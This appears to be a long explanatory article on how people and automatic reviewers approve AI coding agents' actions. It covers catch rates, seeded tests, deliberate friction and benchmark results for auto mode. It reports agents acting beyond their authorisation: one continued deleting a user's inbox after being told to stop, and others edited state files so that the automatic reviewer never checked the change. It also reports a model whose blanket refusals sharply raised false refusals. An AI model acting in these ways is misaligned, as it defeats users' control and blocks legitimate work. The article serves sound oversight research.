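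Realistic tests are harder to create for agent commands than for baggage screening. A gun looks plausible in almost any suitcase, but a command to delete a customer database looks odd in a project that has no database. If a test command doesn't fit the agent's current task, reviewers will spot it too easily and the measured catch rate will be too high. Someone therefore has to write test commands that match each project's files and servers.

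Catch rates also depend on the choice of items. In Yan's experiment, most people who reviewed every action blocked the public post about the user's travels, but few blocked the call to the airport. Two teams' catch rates are comparable only if both teams were tested on the same items, and even then different requests may reach the reviewers. Yan points out that participants who wrote their own rules saw prompts only for actions that those rules sent to them for review, so their high approval rate for those actions doesn't prove that writing rules made them careless.

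### What a catch rate leaves out

Nobody can calculate the sensitivity (d′) of Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, without knowing their false refusal rate. Suppose they refused 3% of harmless commands, which is the share of all permission prompts that Claude Code users refuse. Then

d′ = z(0.136) − z(0.03) = −1.10 − (−1.88) = 0.78

The unhurried reviewer in the opening section had a d′ of 2.1. The testers' d′ depends heavily on the assumed false refusal rate of 3%. At a rate of 1%, it would be 1.23, and at 10% it would be 0.18. If the testers had refused 13.6% of harmless commands, the same share as harmful ones, their d′ would be zero, meaning they were no better than chance at telling the two apart.

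The decline in catch rates during sessions is also ambiguous without the false refusal rates. The table combines Anthropic's catch rates for early in a session and after 50 or more prompts with invented false refusal rates. It gives the refusal threshold as −z(false refusal rate), the number of standard deviations above the average harmless proposal.

| Stage of session | Catch rate | Assumed false refusal rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Refusal threshold |
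|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.88 |
| Late, if people became readier to approve | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.58 |
| Late, if people became worse at seeing danger | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.88 |

The catch rate falls by the same amount in both late rows. As with the two hurried reviewers in the opening section, urging people to be stricter would help mainly if they had become more willing to approve.

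Telling the two explanations apart takes many harmless proposals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the false refusal rate from 3% to 0.5%, a team needs about 430 harmless proposals from early in the sessions and another 430 from late in them. Ordinary requests can supply these because nearly all of them are harmless, so the team only needs to plant the dangerous ones. It should exclude refusals unrelated to danger from the count, such as when a programmer prefers a different tool.

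A pooled d′ can also fail to describe any individual tester. If 17% of the testers would catch 80% of dangerous commands and the rest would catch none, the overall catch rate would again be 13.6%. The average would hide the difference between a minority of good reviewers and a large majority of rubber-stampers.

### How many test items does a score need?

The usual formula for estimating a share p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is

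n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Estimating a catch rate of 13.6% to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 1.96² × 0.136 × 0.864 / 0.05², or about 180 test items. A catch rate near 50% would take about 384.

Collecting 180 answers is quick for a team but slow for one person. If one in every 100 requests is a test, someone who reviews 200 requests a day would need 90 working days, and their catch rate may change in that time. Planting one test in every 20 requests would cut this to 18 days but make the workload much less realistic.

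Pooling people has a cost too, because answers from the same person tend to be similar. If 30 people answer six items each and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, the 180 answers are worth only

180 / (1 + 5 × 0.2) = 90

independent ones. Doubling the number of people to 60 would bring the total back to the equivalent of 180.

A reviewer's score on a handful of test items is mostly luck. If 50 equally good reviewers each catch 80% of dangerous proposals in the long run, and each is tested on ten, about six of them will catch six or fewer and about five will catch all ten. A manager who ranked them by these scores would be rewarding and criticising people for chance differences.

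Detecting an outright rubber-stamper takes fewer tests than estimating a catch rate. A reviewer who catches half of all dangerous proposals has only a 3% chance of missing five in a row, so five straight misses are a good reason to look more closely, but they aren't proof of rubber-stamping. In a team of 50 such reviewers, one or two would miss five in a row by chance, and a reviewer with the average paid tester's catch rate would miss five in a row almost half the time.

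### Testing changes what it measures

Test items also make dangerous requests seem more common. If one real request in 1,000 is harmful and a team adds one test for every 100 requests, reviewers will see a dangerous-looking request about 11 times as often as before. Because people report rare targets less readily than common ones, adding tests should raise the catch rate. The rate measured during a month of testing may therefore overstate how well reviewers did the month before.

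If the tests continue permanently, this is partly an advantage, because reviewers should become readier to refuse real dangers too. But as with the bursts of frequent targets in the laboratory, needless refusals will probably increase, and the improvement may not last after the tests stop.

Reviewers may also start to assume that any alarming request is a test. At the rates in this example, they would be right ten times out of eleven. The assumption does no harm as long as refusing is the right response to both tests and real dangers. It becomes dangerous if tests are a nuisance and reviewers learn that approving one makes it go away.

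### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In two prominent cases, people publicly cited short review times as evidence of rubber-stamping. Neither case involved an AI agent, but both show how much people can dispute about a single number.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system that the US health insurer Cigna uses to check bills for certain tests and treatments. Software compares the procedure with the patient's diagnosis, and if they don't match, a company doctor has to sign the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, enough time to read about five words. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to deny 50 claims at a time.

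The number of decisions a reviewer makes is at least as useful for detecting rubber-stamping as the average review time. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. At a minute each, that would have taken about 2,000 hours, six times what a full-time doctor works in that period.

Cigna calls the report distorted. It says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims involved, and that the check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care. In a joint court filing, *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna also says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy, and could work efficiently because the policy already reflected the medical evidence.

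This last argument has some merit. If a rule really settles the case, checking every claim adds little, and a doctor's time is better spent checking the rule. But then the signature on a denial isn't evidence that a doctor considered that patient. A low number of successful appeals wouldn't show that the rule was right either, because Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal. One patient who appealed a denial for a vitamin D test lost at first, then won when an outside doctor read the medical record.

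Policyholders sued Cigna in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let some of their claims proceed. The health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The judge found that Cigna couldn't reasonably read this as allowing an algorithm to decide as long as a director "pushes the button". The judge also accepted that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't oversee the algorithm.

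The judge had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish how long the doctors took. The judge also found that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx. By August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence. According to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the existing schedule put the trial in November 2027.

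### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli army was using an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Longreads (2024) quotes its finding that officers could adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it had chosen someone or examining the raw intelligence. Common Dreams quotes an anonymous source who described having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." The source said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day, and checked only that the target was a man.

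The Israeli military gives a different account. In a statement cited by The Conversation, it says analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the relevant definitions under international law. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible and asks whether anyone analysed the system's suggestions further before they reached the team that carried out the strikes. The rule alone doesn't establish what happened, because some officers could have skipped the examination it requires.

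If the source's account is accurate, what the officers checked matters more than the 20 seconds they took. According to Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza*, +972 also reported that the army knew the system made errors in about 10% of cases. Suppose 10 of every 100 marked people were marked in error, and 9 of those 10 were men. Checking the target's sex would catch one error and miss nine, however long it took. The check could still look like real review in a log, because the officer would have consulted some evidence, spent time on it and occasionally refused.

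### Measuring reviewers fairly

Data collected to catch careless reviewers can also put pressure on careful ones. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, tell the story of Debby Day, who reviewed more complicated requests for the insurer than those in PxDx. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly spreadsheet that compared their output. The reporters could reproduce most of the scores with this formula:

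score = (number of cases × minutes allotted per case) / minutes worked

A doctor who spent six minutes on each four-minute case would score 67%. Cigna told Day to reach 70% or risk losing her job. She said she spent the time correcting files, including one that listed a newborn's mother as the patient and would probably have led to a wrongful denial. She also said nobody would tell her how often appeals overturned doctors' decisions.

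Cigna calls Day a disgruntled former employee. It says that it used the spreadsheet mainly to plan staffing, that the formula may be wrong, and that it doesn't tie doctors' pay to their speed. Whoever is right, a spreadsheet that records speed but not mistakes doesn't show whether a slow reviewer is being thorough.

Mitchell and colleagues describe monitoring reviewers as workplace surveillance and warn that the data can end up in performance evaluations. They also mention Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. A minimum review time would teach reviewers to wait before clicking. A bonus for a high catch rate would reward someone who refused half of all requests at random, because they would catch about half of the harmful ones despite a d′ of zero.

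Auditors should examine the workload before they examine the reviewer. If someone receives 300 requests a day that need three minutes each, proper review would take 15 hours, so a missed test item is stronger evidence of understaffing than of carelessness. The former Cigna executive who led the creation of PxDx told ProPublica that manually reviewing each denial would have required many more doctors. Cigna decided how many doctors to employ, although the doctors' names appeared on the denial letters.

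A team can easily add some safeguards, such as telling reviewers that tests exist without revealing when, and reporting catch rates for groups instead of individuals. It can also respond to a run of misses with a break, a change of task or training, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest when using canaries. If an automatic check flags a reviewer, the team should talk to them before penalizing them. In their survey, Wu and colleagues similarly let language models flag suspicious responses but required a person to check each one before excluding it.

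Many reviewers of coding agents are customers working on their own projects, and no employer is responsible for them. A vendor that planted fake dangers in their sessions would interrupt their work and collect data about their attention, so it should ask them first. Those who agree may be more careful than those who don't, so even a well-run test could overstate how closely the average user checks an agent's actions.

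## When does deliberate friction help?

A team that finds its reviewers approving requests by reflex can slow them down on purpose. Friction is a delay or extra step that makes a reviewer think before deciding. For the agent that wants to delete a group of branches from a shared server, it could take any of these forms:

| Kind of friction | What the reviewer would face | What it should change |
|---|---|---|
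| Enforced wait | The approve button stays inactive for ten seconds | Prevents a reflex keypress and leaves time to read |
| Typed confirmation | The reviewer types the name of the shared server | Draws attention to a detail that is easy to skip |
| Question about consequences | "Who else uses these branches?" | Makes the reviewer predict what the command will do |
| Own answer first | Before seeing the command, the reviewer chooses between deleting local branches and shared ones | Gives the reviewer an independent answer to compare with the agent's |
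| Second reviewer | A colleague also has to approve | Adds someone who may notice other problems and has less to gain from approving |

Mitchell and colleagues propose several forms of deliberate friction for AI agents but did not test them. Their suggested questions include "what assumption does this approval rest on?" They also suggest letting an approval gate offer several options instead of a yes or no, which might help a hurried reviewer who doesn't think to ask the agent to list the options first.

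The program around the agent has to enforce the extra step. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop.

### Thinking before taking advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested friction on people taking advice from a simulated AI. Participants saw a photo of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. The AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. In a quarter of the meals, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

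Some designs showed participants the advice immediately. Others made them wait 30 seconds with a message that the AI was processing the image, give their own answer first, or click a button if they wanted advice. The 199 participants, all online workers in the United States, each tried two designs, with 12 scored meals in each.

| | Advice shown immediately | Advice with friction | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
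| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient to replace when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

When the AI was wrong, its advice lowered the share of correct choices by 41 percentage points without friction and by 22 with it, so friction nearly halved the drop.

Friction didn't improve overall accuracy, though. The averages imply that people with friction chose correctly for about 67% of the meals where the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately. They seem to have become a little more suspicious of good advice too, although a gap this small could be chance. At an approval gate, a few more needless refusals would be worth it to catch many more dangerous commands.

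The three kinds of friction did not differ significantly, so we can't tell from this experiment whether waiting works as well as answering first. The wait also came before the advice, while people were looking at the photo and could work out their own answer. An inactive approve button makes reviewers wait after they have seen the agent's proposal, when it may already have influenced them. In an approval step closer to the experiment, the user would learn that the agent has proposed deleting some branches, say which ones they had in mind, and only then see the command.

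Answering first also seems to help people who are short of time. Hurried people in the alien-doctor experiment accepted fewer flawed recommendations when they answered first, but they took longer.

Users' dislike of friction was milder than the paper's summary suggests. On a five-point scale, people rated the designs with friction as more complex than those without (2.95 against 2.64). They were also slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78) and trusted the AI slightly less, but neither of these two differences was statistically significant. Both were significant among people with a high need for cognition, the psychologists' term for enjoying demanding thought.

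People who like thinking also gained more from friction in one respect. When the AI was wrong, they chose both the right ingredient to replace and the best replacement for 11% of meals with friction and 2% without it. For everyone else the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing the ingredient to replace, so friction helped everyone else too.

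People did best on the meals where the advice was wrong when they used the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses its approval screen by user satisfaction could therefore choose one with which people catch fewer mistakes.

### Does slowness itself help?

*A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) varied only the speed of an algorithm that helped people with simple visual recognition tasks. When the algorithm responded more slowly, people followed it more if it was good and "somewhat less" if it was bad. They had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. In interviews, participants said they had often used the wait to think about the task and compare the algorithm's way of estimating with their own.

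*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human* (2020) found that people judged slow algorithmic predictions to be less accurate and relied on them less, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026). People see prediction as hard for humans, so they take a slow human answer as a sign of effort, but they give an algorithm no credit for taking longer because they see the task as easy for it.

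If this happened at an approval gate, a delay would make people refuse more actions, harmful and harmless alike. Perhaps a delay helps when people can use it to work on their own answer, as they could in the visual tasks, and otherwise only lowers their opinion of the machine. Neither experiment tested a pause that people knew was meant to make them think. The older research reviewed in *Worth the Wait?* found that longer and more variable delays slow users down and frustrate them, which is a reason to keep any pause short and predictable.

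### Time or thought?

A reviewer who is forced to wait may not use the time to think about the decision. Ng and colleagues' experiments on moral dilemmas help separate how long people spend on a decision from what they think about.

Participants judged 48 dilemmas written for the CNI model, which measures sensitivity to moral norms on a scale from 0 to 1. One group followed their first gut reaction, while another thought about reasons that would justify their answers. Thinking about reasons raised sensitivity to norms from 0.40 to 0.49 among 165 online workers and from 0.56 to 0.62 among 249 students.

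A third experiment, with 503 people in Britain, added a group who took a moment to think about their gut reactions.

| Instruction | Sensitivity to norms | Seconds per dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Follow your gut reaction | 0.61 | 27 |
| Think about your gut reaction | 0.59 | 28 |
| Think about reasons | 0.67 | 28 |

The people who thought about reasons became more sensitive to norms but took practically the same time as the others. In the first experiment, they took about six seconds longer per dilemma, but that difference disappeared when Ng and colleagues excluded a few very slow participants. The effect on judgments remained after this exclusion.

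So a wait alone may achieve little once the reviewer has understood the request. But Ng and colleagues didn't force anyone to wait, and a reviewer who hasn't finished reading needs more time.

The wording of the question probably matters too. Thinking about reasons raised sensitivity to consequences in only one of the three experiments, and a reviewer of commands mostly needs to notice consequences. "Whose work will this delete?" therefore seems a better question than "Why are you approving this?" The people who thought about reasons also expected to explain some of their answers later, while the others knew they wouldn't have to. Some of the effect may come from that expectation. If so, a gate would need someone who might read the reviewer's answers.

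Ng and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people answered a dilemma, then evaluated reasons for or against their choice, and rarely changed their minds. So a question that appears only after the reviewer has clicked "approve" may come too late to change the decision.

### Lessons from browser warnings

Web browsers interrupted people with security warnings long before AI agents asked for approval. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Malware and phishing warnings appear when a site is on a list of dangerous sites. SSL warnings appear when the browser can't confirm a site's identity, which can mean an attack but often means the site is misconfigured.

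| Warning | Firefox: ignored by | Firefox: clicks needed | Chrome: ignored by | Chrome: clicks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7% | 1 | 23% | 2 |
| Phishing | 9% | 1 | 18% | 2 |
| SSL | 33% | 3 | 70% | 1 |

People bypassed SSL warnings less often in the browser that required more clicks, but the other warnings show the opposite pattern. In Firefox, 84% of the people who made the first two clicks past an SSL warning also made the third. Akhawe and Felt doubt that clicks explain the 37-point gap between the browsers. Chrome didn't let people past SSL warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, which could account for up to 15 of those points. Firefox could also save a user's exception for a site, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit.

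This suggests that confirmations that only repeat the question may not help much. Typing the name of the affected server should work better than clicking again or typing "yes", because the reviewer has to find the name. However, someone who copies and pastes it may still not think about it.

The timing of the explanation also seems to matter. Chrome described the specific problem on its first screen, and the share of people who continued ranged from 57% for expired certificates to 82% for certificates from an untrusted issuer. Firefox explained the problem in its last dialog, where 80% to 88% continued whatever the problem was. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people who reached that dialog were already determined to visit the site, but it fits the finding that people rarely reconsider after they have decided.

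In a 2006 laboratory experiment that Akhawe and Felt review, 15 of 22 people quickly clicked through an SSL warning without reading it, and only one participant could later describe its contents. Warnings that interrupt people can be more effective. In another experiment they review, simulated phishing attacks succeeded against 90% of people who saw a warning that didn't interrupt them, 45% of those who saw Internet Explorer's interrupting warning, and none of those who saw Firefox's.

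People may be more careless in these experiments than they are in real life. In one, 53% of all participants ignored a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. Friction may likewise look less effective in role-play than it would if the reviewer's own files were at risk.

Habituation, in which people respond less to something as it repeats, is a bigger problem for approval gates. Akhawe and Felt found that people paid less attention to warnings that appeared more often. False alarms may add to the problem. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, and most people heeded them, whereas many SSL warnings were false alarms. Approval prompts resemble SSL warnings because most of the actions needing approval are harmless.

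Technical skill doesn't seem to stop people from dismissing warnings. Linux users ignored 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. If Linux users are more technically skilled on average, as Akhawe and Felt suggest, programmers may also be quick to dismiss friction.

When Google redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to steer people towards leaving the site, the share who left rose from 37% to 62%. An approval gate could similarly make "refuse" the prominent button. This would mainly make reviewers more likely to refuse any action, so they would also refuse more harmless ones. Reviewers need better information to tell harmful actions from harmless ones.

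### Friction in front of AI tools and agents

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists 73 ways to add friction to AI tools, taken from 24 papers of the past five years. One makes people hold down the send button for longer when their prompt is shorter. Another makes programmers answer questions about highlighted parts of AI-written code before they can use it.

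A team could apply the first idea to an approval gate by ending the wait as soon as the reviewer opens the list of branches, so that only reviewers who hadn't looked would have to wait. Some would learn to open the list without reading it, so the team would still need seeded test items to find out whether the design worked.

Hossain and colleagues tested a consequence *statement* at an approval gate. Their fullest prompt, which led to the highest catch rate, stated the combined effect of the agent's steps directly above the decision buttons. Volunteers still had to judge for themselves whether that effect broke the user's rules, and they rated their workload at 43 out of 100, compared with 27 when they saw a short description.

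The consequence statement helped less when the danger depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such proposals with it and 7 of 30 with a plain log. The statement also depends on a program that can work out the consequences. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' program detected 89% of 120 violations, so about one in nine would have reached a reviewer without the right explanation. The experiment can't show what enforced friction would add, because nobody had to wait or answer a question before approving.

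Yan's participants who wrote rules in advance could decide before the agent acted, but they mostly chose "ask me". Their rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but did not reliably reduce total time once the time spent writing rules was included. A rule such as "ask me about deletions" also gives the reviewer nothing to compare with the agent's proposal. Answering first probably works only if people give a definite answer, such as "only the branches on my own computer".

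### When is friction worth its cost?

Friction takes time on every request but helps only when an action is harmful and the reviewer would otherwise have approved it. It is worth adding when

p × Δc × L > k

Here p is the probability that a request is harmful, Δc is the gain in catch rate, L is the loss from a harmful action that goes through, and k is the cost of the friction per request.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, friction raises the catch rate from 14% to 50%, and it uses $1.50 of the reviewer's time. The break-even loss is

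1.50 / (0.001 × 0.36) ≈ $4,200

The reviewer has to go through the extra step about 2,800 times to catch one more harmful action, at a total cost of about $4,200. The extra step is worth adding if the average harmful action would do more than $4,200 in damage. Losing a week of a colleague's work might cost that much, but losing a folder of temporary files wouldn't.

Only the 14% was measured, among Anthropic's paid testers. The harm rate and the 50% are assumptions. People have reached catch rates above 50% in experiments where harm was common, but that doesn't show that friction would raise them that high when harm is rare. The $1.50 is the cost of 45 seconds of someone's time at $120 an hour.

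The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Friction pays above a loss of |
|---|---|
| None | $4,200 |
| 1 in 100 requests is harmful | $420 |
| 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful | $42,000 |
| The catch rate rises only to 20% | $25,000 |
| A three-second wait costs $0.10 and raises the catch rate to 15% | $10,000 |
| An automatic reviewer has already blocked 89% of harmful actions | $38,000 |
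| A second reviewer costs another $1.50 and raises the catch rate from 50% to 75% | $6,000 |

A short wait can be less worthwhile than a question that takes more time and effort to answer, if the wait hardly changes what people catch. The probability of harm matters just as much, so the same question can be well worth asking before a deletion on a shared server but a waste of time before an edit to a text file.

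The last row applies if two reviewers each catch 50% of harmful actions, make independent mistakes, and can each block an action alone. If each refuses 10% of harmless actions, the pair will refuse 19%. Real reviewers tend to miss the same well-disguised commands, and someone who knows a colleague has already approved may look less carefully. The second reviewer should therefore decide without seeing the first reviewer's answer. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approval.

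The rule so far leaves out needless refusals. If friction raises the false refusal rate by Δf and each needless refusal costs D, the condition becomes

p × Δc × L > k + (1 − p) × Δf × D

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the false refusal rate was about six percentage points higher with the fullest prompt than with the simplest. If friction raises the rate by the same amount and each false refusal wastes five minutes ($10), the break-even loss in the original example rises from $4,200 to about $5,800.

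### Habit, emergencies and the off switch

Reviewers can get used to friction just as they get used to prompts. Suppose the gain in catch rate starts at 36 points and halves every 50 times a reviewer goes through the extra step, a rate invented for illustration. The average gain is then about 19 points over the first 100 uses, with a break-even loss of $7,700, but only 5 points over 500 uses, with a break-even loss of $29,000. Adding friction to every request could therefore waste most of its effect on harmless ones. Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the most effective kinds of friction for the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision substantially.

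In an emergency, a delay can cost far more than the reviewer's wages. If a server is leaking data at a cost of $10 a second, making the agent wait 30 seconds before disconnecting it adds $300 to the cost of friction. With the other numbers unchanged, the wait would be worthwhile only if a wrong disconnection did more than about $840,000 of damage. Delays also cost more when other requests are waiting for the same reviewer.

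Showing a patient's photo at the top of the electronic health record is a safeguard that takes no extra time. Hospital staff place fewer than 1 in 1,000 medical orders for the wrong patient, but the rate may reach 2 in 1,000 in emergency departments, where work is hurried and a delay could be dangerous. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covers more than 2.5 million orders for 71,851 patients, and the photos were associated with significantly fewer of these errors. The study wasn't randomised, so patients with photos may have differed from the rest. Still, an approval gate could copy the idea by always showing the name of a live or shared server in a distinctive colour.

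The most serious drawback is that users may switch the prompts off. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions already start with them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, actions ran with automatic approval, which some users had chosen to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt gave the user too little information, for example by showing a command without its effect on their files. The reports can't show how often switching prompts off leads to trouble, but they show that frustrated users can easily do it.

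If friction raises the catch rate from 14% to 50% among people who keep their prompts on, 72% of users would have to switch prompts off before the overall catch rate fell back to 14%. If friction raises the catch rate only to 20%, 30% switching them off would be enough. Weak friction can therefore easily lower the overall catch rate if it annoys people into switching prompts off.

A program could also offer to stop asking after a user has approved the same kind of action many times. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may be approving out of fatigue. If the program stopped asking, a user who had approved ten deletions without reading them would get no prompt for the eleventh.

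## Which decisions should wait for a person?

Careful review is worthwhile only for some requests, so somebody has to choose which ones a person sees. Anthropic and OpenAI use automatic reviewers for routine approvals and people for plans and high-stakes changes. Mitchell and colleagues want companies to redesign agents and jobs so that people can review well and keep their skills. Others argue that a person should make certain decisions even where a machine makes fewer mistakes, because someone has to be accountable for those decisions.

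### Giving routine approvals to a machine

Developers base their case for fewer approval prompts on how people handle routine ones. In Anthropic's test, the automatic reviewer caught 89% of dangerous commands, while the paid testers caught 13.6%. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of users in its internal traffic had allowed every command beginning with "python", and it says people also approve commands without fully understanding the consequences. Fewer prompts should also reduce time pressure, since someone who gets five requests a day can spend several minutes on each.

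Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) interviews staff at three companies that use auto mode, who make similar exceptions. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs three or four agents in auto mode at once but checks every review of a colleague's code before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. A cloud engineer at the software company Gusto leaves auto mode when working on production systems and verifies each call by hand. Anthropic published these interviews to promote auto mode, so the exceptions users make are more informative than their praise.

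### How an automatic reviewer sorts actions

Claude Code checks each action in a fixed order. It first applies any rules the user has written for particular commands. According to Anthropic, it then lets the agent read files and edit most files in its working folder without further checks. Nearly everything else goes to the automatic reviewer, which has a long list of written rules, mostly about whether the action can be undone, how much it would destroy, and where it would send data.

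- Reversibility: the automatic reviewer blocks the permanent destruction of files that existed before the session. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code looks up whether there is any and tells the automatic reviewer.
- Destructiveness: it blocks mass deletions in cloud storage and commands on a shared computing cluster that would also hit other users' jobs. The agent may delete the exact jobs it started itself.
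- Destination: it trusts the working folder and the code servers connected to it when the session began. Everywhere else counts as external until the user or company lists it as trusted. A server that the agent connects during the session stays untrusted, so the agent can't create its own approved destination.

Users can override many of these blocks, but only by being specific. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history on a shared server, but "force-push this branch" does. A few rules apply whatever the user says, including the ban on sending private data to outsiders.

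When auto mode blocks an action, the Claude Code agent learns the reason and usually tries something else. Claude Code goes back to prompting the user only after repeated blocks, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the waiting action. If nobody is available to answer, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with the rest of its task. In Codex, OpenAI similarly instructs an agent whose request was denied to find "a materially safer path" or stop and ask.

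Users can also reserve a decision in advance, for example by telling the agent to wait for their review before deploying. The automatic reviewer should then block deployment until they lift the restriction. But the instruction can get lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. A written rule that requires the user's approval before "git push" is more reliable, although it covers only commands that begin with those words, and an agent can write the same push in other ways.

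### The AmPermBench tests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) was the first independent evaluation of auto mode. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches. The user's goal is always clear, but the request is deliberately unclear about which objects the agent may change or how risky the change is. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

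Part of the problem was that the automatic reviewer didn't check 37% of all changes, because the agents made them by editing files in the working folder. For example, when the usual clean-up command wasn't available, agents edited the files that record the system's state. In these clean-up tasks, 93% of out-of-scope actions weren't blocked.

The automatic reviewer also missed 70% of the out-of-scope actions it did check. Being stricter wouldn't have solved this. The published percentages imply that it blocked 27 of 91 out-of-scope actions (30%) and 22 of 69 authorised ones (32%). Its sensitivity was therefore

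d′ = z(0.297) − z(0.319) = −0.53 − (−0.47) = −0.06

which is no better than chance.

Anthropic has changed the product since then. In August, it listed recent additions such as the check for unsaved work, rules on where the agent may share different kinds of data, and bans that no user request can lift. The rules in force in November also block the agent from deleting many resources that it didn't create and the user didn't name. But ordinary edits in the working folder still skip the automatic reviewer, so the gap that Ji and colleagues found remains.

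Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks on newer versions of three coding agents in November. Claude Code's automatic reviewer missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%), and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%). The 54% covers only actions that reached the automatic reviewer, so it is comparable with April's 70%, not the 81%. The comparison is still rough because the models and labels had changed and the sample was only 24 actions. In two later rounds with the same 24 actions, Claude Code's reviewer missed 10 and 16.

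For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that the action broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention that limit. A reviewer who didn't already know the rule couldn't have caught the mistake, however much time they had.

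Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could change. Miss rates for the three products fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and Claude Code's false refusal rate fell from 42% to 2%. When the agents restarted the tasks with this sentence included, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The sentences came from the answer key, so they were always correct and complete, whereas real users will forget some limits. Still, users may prevent more harm by taking a minute to state limits before the agent starts than by taking the same minute to review its requests for approval.

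A stronger model didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 let through just 1 of Claude Code's 24 out-of-scope actions, but only because it refused to judge any request that needed closer examination, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. In a separate set of 224 authorised actions, the number wrongly refused rose from 23 to 134.

Codex's automatic reviewer rates how clearly the user authorised an action and how much harm it could do. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk. It approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, nearly always mentioning that the effect was small, contained or reversible, but a user may not want an action even if it can be undone.

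Tests with deliberate attacks gave better results. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions, the automatic reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test hidden instructions designed to hijack an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model using Codex's automatic reviewer. However, only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with no automatic reviewer, so the models themselves prevented most of the attacks.

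### Designing the work around the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues object that handing more work to machines leaves people less able to step in. They draw on what Lisanne Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983, that the more an automatic system does, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures. If an automatic reviewer settles all but five requests a day, those five will probably be the hardest, and the person reviewing them will be out of practice.

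They would automate checks that need no judgement, set limits in advance on what an agent may do alone, and group related actions so that a reviewer can judge a whole piece of work. Employers would schedule breaks for reviewers, rotate them between tasks, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI.

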